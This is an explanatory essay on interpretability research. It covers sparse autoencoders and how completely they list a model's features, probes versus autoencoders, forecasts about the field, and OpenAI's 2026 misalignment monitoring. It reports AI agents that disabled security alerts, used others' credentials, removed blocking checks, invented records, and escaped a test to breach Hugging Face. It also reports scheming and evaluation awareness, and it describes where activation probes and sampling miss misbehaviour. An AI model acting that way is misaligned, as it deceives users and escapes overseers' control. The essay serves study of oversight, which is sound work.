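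Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found "misaligned persona" features that were more active in misaligned models. Strengthening one of these features made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing the internals changed the behaviour. OpenAI suggested that the work might lead to an early warning system for misalignment during training. But the researchers had created the misalignment themselves and knew which models had it, so they hadn't shown that a search could find a persona nobody suspected.

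OpenAI wrote in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that addressing scheming, in which a model hides its misalignment, probably requires tools that reveal a model's motives, not just its inputs and outputs. It used the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which anyone can read without decoding activations. But OpenAI warned that this works only if developers don't train the model to make its reasoning look good.

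### Measuring alignment in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, seven months before its four-year deadline, OpenAI published an account of how it measures alignment. It wrote that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so it relies on three partial methods.

The first is a fixed set of tests for known failures, such as bypassing an explicit denial of permission or hiding from the user that a task went wrong. OpenAI's main worry about these tests is evaluation awareness. In one study, it looked at models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the reverse of the Anthropic case, in which a model behaved worse once researchers suppressed its recognition of a test. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do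 better in real use, so the tests are still useful for ranking models, but not for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

OpenAI also observes models during training and real work. In one case, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. OpenAI also compares models by having them continue the same past conversations, with identifying details removed. These conversations cover ordinary use well, but rare failures may not appear for a long time.

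OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to provoke misbehaviour, changing the situation after each attempt. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make this kind of auditing a core part of its safety cases, the arguments it makes that a model is safe enough.

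The auditor agents recognisably carry out the automated search for problematic behaviour that OpenAI planned in 2023. OpenAI's explanation of the three methods does not include an equivalent search of model internals. If a model never misbehaved for the auditors because it recognised them, none of the three methods would examine its activations to find out why.

### Activation classifiers as a first filter

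OpenAI does read activations in the monitoring that supplies some of this evidence. It expanded the system after July 2026, when its agents escaped a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more computing power. The whole system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

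In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI called the classifiers "Layer 0: activation probes". They are followed by a model that reviews the agent's conversation, reasoning and actions, then an investigating agent and, for sensitive work, a check against network records. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*, OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. It also sends a random 5 percent of the activity they don't flag for further review.

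This is a sensible use for an unreliable detector. The hypothetical detector from earlier catches 90 percent of lies, but most of its alarms are false, and it flags 100,800 statements out of a million. The random sample adds about 45,000 more, so the reviewer reads less than 15 percent of the total, including about 905 of the 1,000 lies. The detector would be nearly useless as evidence that a model is honest, but it saves a lot of reading.

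The probes' weak point is misbehaviour they don't recognise. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company was still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, which is why it takes the random sample. A kind of failure that happened 100 times would almost certainly appear in the sample, while one that happened only once would have a 1 in 20 chance.

OpenAI doesn't use the probes on some of its most important work. Its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, and internal use of its coding agent Codex go straight to the model reviewer, which reads text and actions. NDTV Profit attributes this to the "sensitivity of the probes", which might mean that the probes raise too many alarms or miss too much. This work still gets closer review than the rest.

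OpenAI has reported encouraging results for the system as a whole. When it replayed the Hugging Face incident, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, over 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent party has published a check of this reconstruction. In September the monitors also caught a real escape within 15 minutes during a training run. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed, and they contributed nothing to the September result if that run was one of those that skip them.

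OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour "from a model's reasoning and actions". Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help but thought it looked a lot like contract work.

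## 2024 to early 2025: what scaling up sparse autoencoders showed

By 2024, the hope of listing every feature and Anthropic's statement that the next obstacle was "engineering rather than science" both depended on the same experiment, which was to train sparse autoencoders on a large model in public use and see how much of the model the listed features covered. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) with Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic had released in March.

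### Lists of up to 34 million features

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from the residual stream in the middle of the model. The residual stream is the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. Using it took less computation than using a layer's neurons, and they expected to find abstract concepts there.

| Features in the list | Share that were dead | Live features |
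|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The longest list had eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many live features. Some of the dead features may have been real features for very rare things, since a feature active once in 100 million tokens would usually not be active in the sample. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

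Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the copy of the activations rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance. On this scale, always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 100. The features therefore missed up to 35 percent of the variance at this one point in the model.

The features they did find were impressive. One responded to mistakes in code, including the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers gave the model correct code and forced the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message. When they gave it faulty code and forced the feature far below zero, it predicted what the code would have printed without the bug. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature.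 Many features also responded to pictures of the thing they stood for, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. That eases the worry that features found in one collection of texts might mean nothing outside it.

The researchers also found features for deception, power-seeking, secrecy and biological weapons. When they raised the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user. Templeton and colleagues still warned against reading much into the existence of such features, because "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world" are different things. Elhage and colleagues had conceded the same point in 2022.

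Feature names also need careful interpretation. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the paper, objects that most text activating the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had seen that the feature responds weakly to other bridges and monuments, but they weren't very worried because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer the model, but an auditor who trusted the name would misread most of the feature's activity.

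### Sixty percent of London's boroughs

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete the lists were by picking families of things the model knows about and checking how many members had a feature. They gave the model a short phrase that named one member, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation identified that specific member.

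Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features in the largest sparse autoencoder for only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing. The test may understate coverage a little, because it checked only the top five features and a borough's feature could have ranked sixth, but that seems unlikely to account for all 13.

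A model may be able to represent a concept even if the sparse autoencoder has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. This is reassuring if the aim is a rough description of the model, but it is a problem for an auditor, who can't use a list of features to rule out a concept.

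The three lists also helped to settle whether a short list covers the same concepts as a long one in less detail, a question Bricken and colleagues had left open in 2023. Sometimes it does, as when a single "San Francisco" feature in the shortest list became two in the middle list and eleven in the longest. But the two longer lists also had a group of earthquake features with no related feature nearby in the shortest one, so the shortest list lacked even a vague version of them.

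### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

Whether a concept gets a feature depends mostly on how often it comes up. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, counted how often they occurred in data like the autoencoders' training data, and checked which ones had features. Common elements almost always did, and rare ones didn't.

Each of the three lists had about even odds of including a concept whose frequency was roughly 1 divided by the list's number of live features. The exact frequency for even odds was slightly lower in all three. The longest list had about 12 million live features, so it had about even odds of including a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens.

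A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears about once in every 750 million words, or some 7,500 long books.

1. Even odds of a feature need about a billion live features.
2. That is about 83 times as many as the 12 million in the longest list.
3. If 65 percent of the entries were dead again, the full list would need about 2.9 billion entries.
4. The cost of training an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues expected the amount of data, and so the number of steps, to grow in proportion to the features. The cost would then rise by a factor of about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000.

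After all that, nearly half of the concepts this rare would still have no feature of their own.

In April 2025 Amodei estimated that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be about 3 percent of a billion. But he seems to have counted every feature in the largest sparse autoencoder. Counting only the live features gives about 1.2 percent. Both figures fit his description of a small fraction, so the difference doesn't affect his argument, but it matters for estimating how many concepts remain to be found.

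Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even within the one layer they had studied. They had no estimate of how many features there were and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. They wrote that getting all the features in all layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models", that this "won't be tenable", and that the field must find far more efficient algorithms.

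### Olah's dark matter

Two months later Chris Olah, one of the paper's co-authors, explained in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) why he thought so many features were missing. The longest list of features, which he put at 13 million, included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and which streets cross. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, so there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer. That would make at least 1.3 billion, close to the figure Amodei gave the following spring.

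Olah suggested that the vast majority of features might be extremely rare, and that without a big breakthrough it might be "effectively impossible" to find those rarer than some level. He compared them to dark matter in its original sense, matter that astronomers can't observe directly but whose influence they can see. In this analogy, sparse autoencoders were the telescope. A better one would show fainter stars, but a large part of the sky might stay dark permanently. He thought the open question was whether anyone could make the method orders of magnitude more efficient, which he considered very uncertain but not totally impossible.

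He added that the rare features matter less because they are rare. This is surely right for understanding what a model usually does, but the fault an auditor is looking for may be rare by nature, like the rule that makes a model give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

Strategic deception relies on concepts such as truth and other people's beliefs, which are common in ordinary text, so even a list of 12 million features probably includes some version of them. The list is more likely to be missing a feature for the circumstance that triggers the deception.

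### GPT-4 with a tenth of the computing power

In June 2024, OpenAI published a list of 16 million GPT-4 features found by the interpretability group of its disbanded Superalignment team. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 40 billion tokens to train the autoencoder that produced these features.

Gao and colleagues improved the method in two ways. They removed the penalty on total feature strength, which distorts the copy, and instead kept only the *k* strongest features for each token, setting the rest to zero. Anthropic's team soon reproduced the benefit of this change. Gao and colleagues also found a way to revive dead features, so that only 7 percent were dead at the end of training. This gave them roughly 15 million live features from a list half as long as Anthropic's.

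The more important contribution was a better measure of what a list misses. Researchers had usually compared a model's loss when it runs on the autoencoder's copy of its activations with its loss when the activations are set to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 has a loss of 2.00 with its own activations, 2.18 with the copy and 12.00 with zeros. The copy then recovers 9.82 of the 10 points of loss that the zeros added, or 98.2 percent, which is the score the autoencoder actually got on the old measure. Even a poor copy scores well on this measure, because setting the whole residual stream to zero wrecks the model.

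Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the autoencoder's copy of its activations. They found that it would take about 10 percent of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The estimate is based on average loss over all text, so it doesn't show which abilities went missing. Safety teams often want to examine how a model differs from a predecessor trained with a tenth of the computing power.

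A longer list would help, but perhaps not enough. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, where *n* is the number of features in the list and *k* is the number active on each token:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The first part shrinks as the list gets longer, but the second part doesn't contain *n*, so a longer list can't reduce it. With 128 active features, the formula gives an error of about 23 percent of the variance for a list of 16 million and about 20 percent for a list of a billion, with a floor of about 18 percent. A billion is far beyond any list that they trained, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

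Gao and colleagues were surprised to find a floor below which the error did not fall. The remaining error might be unstructured noise, which an auditor could ignore without losing anything. It might instead be a sign that the activations contain other kinds of structure, in which case no list of features could be complete. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need longer lists to reach the same error, so an auditor's work grows as laboratories build bigger models.

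### No answer key

Templeton and colleagues described a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reproduce a model's activations accurately while using few features at a time. Both goals are only proxies for finding features that people can understand, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other.

Anthropic's team had already run into this. It tried a different penalty that improved both measured numbers, but the features became harder to interpret, for reasons the team didn't know, so it dropped the idea. Some of its later tests, on other methods with similar side effects, made the team think it might have judged the penalty too harshly. Even with numbers for both versions, its researchers couldn't say with confidence which list of features was better.

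One way around this is to use synthetic data in which the researcher has planted the features, so the right answer is known in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features. That is a poor result on the kind of test where success would be easiest to recognise. However, synthetic data may be unlike the activations of a real model, and the figure shouldn't be applied to Claude or GPT-4.

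### Google DeepMind tries to use the features

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders. In its first progress update, the team gave its two main goals as scaling them to larger models and doing more basic science on them. By early 2025 it wanted to know whether this work was proving useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with something as hard as finding deception, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler tools couldn't.

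They chose to detect harmful intent in user requests, even when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) had made the model comply. They used Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

The team expected the autoencoder to do especially well on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as one set ending in brackets more often. A detector that could use only a few meaningful features would be less likely to make this mistake.

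The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that came from different datasets and used different tricks. The training examples included four jailbreaks, and the test examples included two others. Both sets also contained harmful requests that a small change had made harmless. For instance, some training prompts asked only how many words a harmful text contained, and some test prompts asked for the text in capitals.

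Linear probes were nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using the single best feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could fit them and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had hoped it would do better. The autoencoder had learned from ordinary text, so the team trained it further on chat conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap.

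Another of the team's tests gives the strongest evidence about enumeration. A linear probe did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts when the team trained it on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the real ones, so the copy left out some of the information about harmful intent. An auditor who read every feature in this list would have missed information that a simple classifier easily found in the same model.

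One possible reason is that Gemma doesn't represent harmful intent as one concept, and the probe combines many concepts. Another is that the concept is there but the autoencoder failed to learn it. The team couldn't tell which, but thought the result counted against using sparse autoencoders for such tasks either way.

They called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change course. Similar results from other groups on other tasks persuaded them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods did as well as sparse autoencoders in several settings where they had expected the autoencoders to have an advantage. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that promising results had misled them at first, and that the improvement disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong rival method. The two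 studies share some authors, including Neel Nanda, so they aren't fully independent, but the researchers had wanted the method to succeed.

DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It thought the field had probably put too much effort into them, and that they were unlikely to be a "gamechanger" any time soon and "plausibly never will be". It kept them as one tool among others, and in December 2025 it revised its wider aim of full understanding. Nanda later wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that in the first half of 2024 the technique had "some pretty mediocre metrics".

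### When nobody knows what to look for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that DeepMind's comparison suited the probe, because the team had thousands of labelled examples of harmful intent. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find properties that researchers did not think to label.

Templeton and colleagues made this argument in 2024 with a small example. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do because the conversation stays in its context. Claude said it had forgotten. The researchers looked at which features were active just before it answered and found one for inner conflict and dilemmas. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for inner conflict to catch this lie. But the researchers knew beforehand that Claude would answer untruthfully,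 so the feature helped explain a known lie.

Researchers first assumed that the features of a network that plays the board game Othello would record whether a square held a black or a white piece. The network instead recorded whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Probing for black and white relies on the wrong assumption, whereas using an autoencoder requires no assumption about colours.

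In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same handful of examples that had led them to a feature. They couldn't interpret the probes' directions, and in most cases couldn't use them to change the model's behaviour as expected. This is consistent with the DeepMind result, because the probe that did very well had 4,046 examples, while the one that did badly had only one or two. With enough examples, a probe is the better tool and takes much less compute. Templeton and colleagues wrote that it remained to be seen whether the advantage of features over probes was compelling in practice.

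DeepMind's own project offers some support for the defenders. The team found accidental differences between its datasets, such as the brackets, by looking at which features its detectors were using. It then cleaned the data before the comparison, which helped the probes. The team remained particularly excited about using autoencoders to investigate mysterious failures. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also spot accidental patterns and poor data, so this advantage may be smaller than it looks. They didn't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Anthropic has kept working with sparse autoencoders, and researchers in its fellows programme still called them "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates* (2026).

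If the defenders are right, a partial list of features helps with detection. It doesn't help much with verification, where the missing features matter as much as the listed ones.

### How the hope and the forecast fared

Researchers had set no deadline for listing every feature, but by early 2025 they clearly hadn't done it. The best list for Claude 3 Sonnet held about 1 percent of the concepts that Amodei thought even a small model might have, and it covered a single layer. The researchers who made it said that completing it with their methods wasn't feasible. A far more efficient method might still make a complete list possible, but the floor in OpenAI's formula and the information missing from Gemma's list are reasons to doubt that efficiency is the only obstacle. The results so far support Olah's 2023 warning of "a significant chance of not working."

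Anthropic's October 2023 statement was less accurate, although part of it was right. The company had worried that sparse autoencoders might not work on large models, and within eight months its engineers had shown that they do. If "interpreting" a large model only meant finding many understandable features in it, engineering was the next obstacle, and Anthropic overcame it.

The statement was wrong if interpreting large language models means understanding them, as most readers would assume. Templeton and colleagues had built an enormous autoencoder but couldn't tell whether its features were the right ones or how many were missing. They distinguished superficial limitations from "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research", which included judging the quality of a list of features, finding all the features, and handling features spread across several layers. In July 2024, after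 the progress on superposition, Olah counted five major hurdles that remained to understanding neural networks mechanistically. He was optimistic about making progress on many of them, partly because so few people had tried.

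## Predictions by critics, surveys and forecasters

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Stephen Casper listed ten things that the company's next sparse autoencoder paper might do and gave each a probability. Casper was then a doctoral student at MIT and had no part in the paper. He had argued in a series of posts, the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", that interpretability tools were struggling to be useful. His list was useful as a forecast partly because it could soon be checked against the paper.

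### Ten predictions about one paper

Casper graded the list of forecasts in *EIS XIII* (2024), on the day the paper came out. The last column below gives the squared error of each forecast, which the Brier score averages.

| What the paper would do | Probability | Did it? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
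| 2. Turn hand-picked features up or down to test what they mean | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3. Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its features and beat standard cheap methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 5. Show that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs on the autoencoder's copy | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
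| 7. Find and fix a new fault that wasn't in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8. Detect unusual inputs without examples of them | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| 9. Train a model to behave well while its features are disturbed | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10. Make arbitrary edits to a model | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

Casper expected the first three of his 10 accomplishments for sparse autoencoders because researchers had already done similar things. He thought none of the three would show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other techniques. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a question titled *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* that reproduces his reasoning for each item.

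He called the second item "streetlight edits", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see. If researchers find a feature that seems to represent the Golden Gate Bridge and use it to make the model talk about the bridge, they have chosen an edit they already had reason to think would work. The tenth item would require them to try a random sample of edits from someone else's paper. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* described the experiments in the May paper as "qualitative" and examined a more practical question, whether steering could reduce social biases.

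The fifth item depends on an autoencoder learning to copy only the kind of activations it was trained on. If its training data left out bomb-making instructions, its copies might be too poor for the model to give them, even after a jailbreak. Casper thought this could be useful, but that it would count as a success for sparse autoencoders only if they did better than simpler forms of compression.

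### Scoring the list

The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened. It is the average, over all predictions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Casper gave the sixth item a probability of 0.25 and it didn't happen, so its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625. His ten squared errors add up to 0.2226, which gives a Brier score of 0.022. This is the best score his probabilities could have earned, because everything he thought likely happened and nothing he thought unlikely did. If events happened as often as his probabilities implied, his expected score would be about 0.10. He was either a little lucky or a little too cautious, and ten predictions are too few to tell which.

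Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Suppose Casper believed that the sixth item had a 25 percent chance but said 5 percent to look tougher. He would be right most of the time, but his expected squared error would rise from 0.19 to 0.23, because his error would be much larger in the one case out of four where the item happened.

Nobody can calculate a score for Anthropic's 2023 statement that the next obstacle was "engineering rather than science", because Anthropic gave no probability and people who agree about every result in *Scaling Monosemanticity* can still disagree about whether the statement was true. With a list of specific predictions, people can at least disagree about one item at a time. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee (2026) similarly argues that interpretability methods must produce falsifiable, reproducible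 and predictive claims.

### Did the paper fall short?

Casper also scored the paper with his own rule. For each item, the paper earned 1 − *p* if it did the item and lost *p* if it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had given that item. The paper did the first three items, earning 0.26, but not the other seven, losing 1.00, for a total of −0.74. He concluded that the paper "underperformed my expectations", though he also thought it was full of brilliant experiments.

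His total is the number of items the paper achieved, 3, minus the number his probabilities implied, 3.74. A gap of that size is weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. If the items were independent, his own probabilities gave a 33 percent chance that none of the last seven would happen. The chance was probably higher, because a paper that makes one careful comparison with rival methods is likely to make several, so the items probably weren't independent.

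It also depends on a judgement about the sixth item. Casper's original heading asked only for finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, but his explanation added that the result would have to compete with screening the data to be useful. When he marked the paper, he treated competitiveness as part of the test. A commenter asked whether the paper's steering experiments were practical enough. Casper answered that the researchers hadn't chosen the edits in advance or compared their method with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour.

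That standard is reasonable, but a more generous judge might have counted the feature that made Claude stop claiming it had forgotten a word. Counting it would have raised the paper's total by 1, to +0.26, and reversed Casper's verdict that the paper fell short of his expectations. His Brier score would have worsened to 0.072, which is still good.

### The argument over "safety washing"

Casper's larger complaint, which didn't depend on the score, was his suspicion that "safety washing", or presenting research as safety work to win favourable attention, might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. He objected to broad claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", the lack of peer review, and the publicity that came with each paper. As an example of the consequences, he cited a policy memo that dismissed safety advocates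 on the grounds that interpretability was solved.

The memo came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. In the replies to *EIS XIII*, Cody Rushing said it was unfair to blame Anthropic for this. Olah had told the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us", and in the paper, the researchers said they couldn't tell whether they were getting at the fundamental thing they cared about. Neel Nanda agreed that the fault was the firm's. Another commenter said the same claim appeared in a letter to President Biden that the programmer John Carmack and others had signed. Carmack said he hadn't proofread it, and he and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz admitted that the claim was false.

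Casper accepted that these points were basically fair, but still thought Anthropic's broad claims contributed to the misconception. This seems right because, although Andreessen Horowitz is responsible for what it told Parliament, a claim like "produce interpretable features for large models" is easy to repeat without its qualifications.

In other replies, Chris Leong defended Anthropic's research priorities, arguing that outsiders could run many of the missing comparisons but only a laboratory could find out whether the method worked on a large model. Aaron Scher looked at the feature for AI systems becoming uncontrollable and found closely related text among its weakest activations, including a line about machines programmed to destroy all other technology. To avoid missing relevant text, an alarm based on this feature would seemingly have to go off at any activation at all, so it would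 presumably go off very often.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought others systematically overrated this kind of work. He was most doubtful about listing features to test for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only to hide other aims. He said this probably needed much harder technology and much more precise results to give "more than a bit or two of evidence". One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so if a model seemed equally likely to be deceptive or honest, one bit of evidence for honesty would cut the chance of deception to 33 percent. Two bits would cut it to 20 percent, which is still too high to count as verification.

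### A second list, with tougher conditions

By October 2024 Casper had become more optimistic. He sorted interpretability work into five levels of rigour: asserting an interpretation, testing a simple prediction from it, demonstrating a useful task under easy conditions, doing a useful task at least as well as other methods, and making AI safer on balance. He thought researchers had only barely reached the fourth level and hadn't reached the fifth. His favourite example was a study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted concepts from the network and used them to teach skilled players something new.

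He then made eight predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven resemble items on his first list, so readers can compare his probabilities, but the October versions all explicitly require the method to compete with suitable rivals.

| What the next paper would show | May 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the training data | 25% | 60% |
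| Detecting unusual inputs | 15% | 20% |
| Finding new inputs that make a model misbehave | not listed | 20% |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that wasn't in the data | 5% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning through features | 20% | 15% |
| Making arbitrary edits | 5% | 15% |
| Training against disturbed features | 10% | 10% |
| Suppressing harmful behaviours that weren't in the data | 20% | 10% |

Casper's October probabilities add up to 165 percent, so he expected the next paper to do between one and two of these things. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that this was far too high. If the team got a good result on any one of them, it would probably write a paper about just that, and it might also publish negative results or basic science. He suggested predicting whether each thing would happen by a given date. Casper replied that expecting 1.65 of them didn't seem too crazy, but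 he agreed that the objection was a good point and promised not to complain much if the next paper did only one thing and did it really well. Another commenter assumed that Casper's post referred to a big paper, about as newsworthy as Anthropic's last one.

The critic was right about the wording. "The next paper" referred to a clear event in May, when Anthropic was about to publish. In October it could mean a minor update, and whether the forecast came true would depend on how a laboratory divided its results among papers.

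The closest result to Casper's 60 percent prediction came in March 2025, when Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reported that sparse autoencoders had helped a team uncover a model's hidden objective. But the auditors had to find the cause of the model's behaviour, while the prediction required a repair that could compete with fine-tuning. In one comparison, an ordinary search of the training data by meaning worked as well as the autoencoders.

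Competitiveness mattered even for work that Casper had praised. In 2024 he was impressed by researchers who used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a small model without being told which examples were biased. Later, simply deleting gendered words from the text also did well on the same task. The original experiment still worked, but it was weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it had seemed.

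### Betting on sparse autoencoders

A question on the prediction market Manifold asked whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items on Casper's first list by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three items already counted, so researchers needed five of the remaining seven. At one point before the question closed, its probability stood at 16 percent. Its creator resolved it as "no" on 2 June 2025, after writing that he presumed it hadn't happened and inviting anyone to argue otherwise.

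This is probably the right answer, but the single question left out most of what made the list useful. "No" would have been correct whether researchers had accomplished three of the items or seven. Ten separate questions would have shown which uses were working.

Nanda posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus asking whether, within the next year, someone would use sparse autoencoders or a similar method on a practical task and beat the alternatives. In October 2024 forecasters put the chance at 63 percent. Casper thought this was surprisingly low, partly because he guessed that Nanda's team at DeepMind was working on it.

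DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, and a linear probe beat them. Kantamneni and colleagues, working in a programme run by Nanda, reported in *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their results had become "substantially more negative". These findings went against Casper's advice, but they couldn't settle the question by themselves because one convincing success on any task would have been enough for a "yes".

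A narrower Manifold question, *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?*, concerned a change Anthropic had made to its training method in April 2024. It named the three open models to use, linked to a full method for comparing the features, and would resolve as "yes" if anyone ran the comparison and got a statistically significant result. These terms were much more precise than most statements about interpretability, but only two people had traded on the question and the price was still 50 percent, so the price is little evidence of what knowledgeable people expected.

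### What AI researchers expected for 2028

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed a much broader set of people: 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The survey defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way that people can understand. Most thought this unlikely, and only 20 percent gave it better than even odds.

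The 20 percent is a share of respondents, not their average forecast. If 80 percent of them had put the chance at 45 percent and the rest at 70 percent, the survey would have reported the same share, but the average forecast would have been 50 percent.

The question has a date, but it would be hard to resolve because checking whether an AI's explanation is correct requires an independent way of finding out its real reasons, which interpretability researchers are trying to develop. The question is also about the explanations a system itself gives to ordinary users. If a laboratory's researchers could trace any decision through a model's circuits in 2028, but the model still gave its users made-up reasons, the pessimists would be right.

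## April 2025: Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He didn't explain the wording of the goal.

Press reports made the goal sound both weaker and stronger than it was. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, wrote that the company aimed "to reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027". This omits the word "interpretability", so a company could meet the goal by testing how models behave without looking inside them. The word "decode" in the headline suggests full understanding, which Amodei hadn't promised for any year.

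### A goal, a bet and a warning

Amodei made two other dated statements that people often confuse with the goal. He bet strongly that an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI", would exist within 5 to 10 years. He also warned that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027".

| | Goal | Bet | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
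| Outcome defined? | No | No | Only by the image of a country of geniuses |
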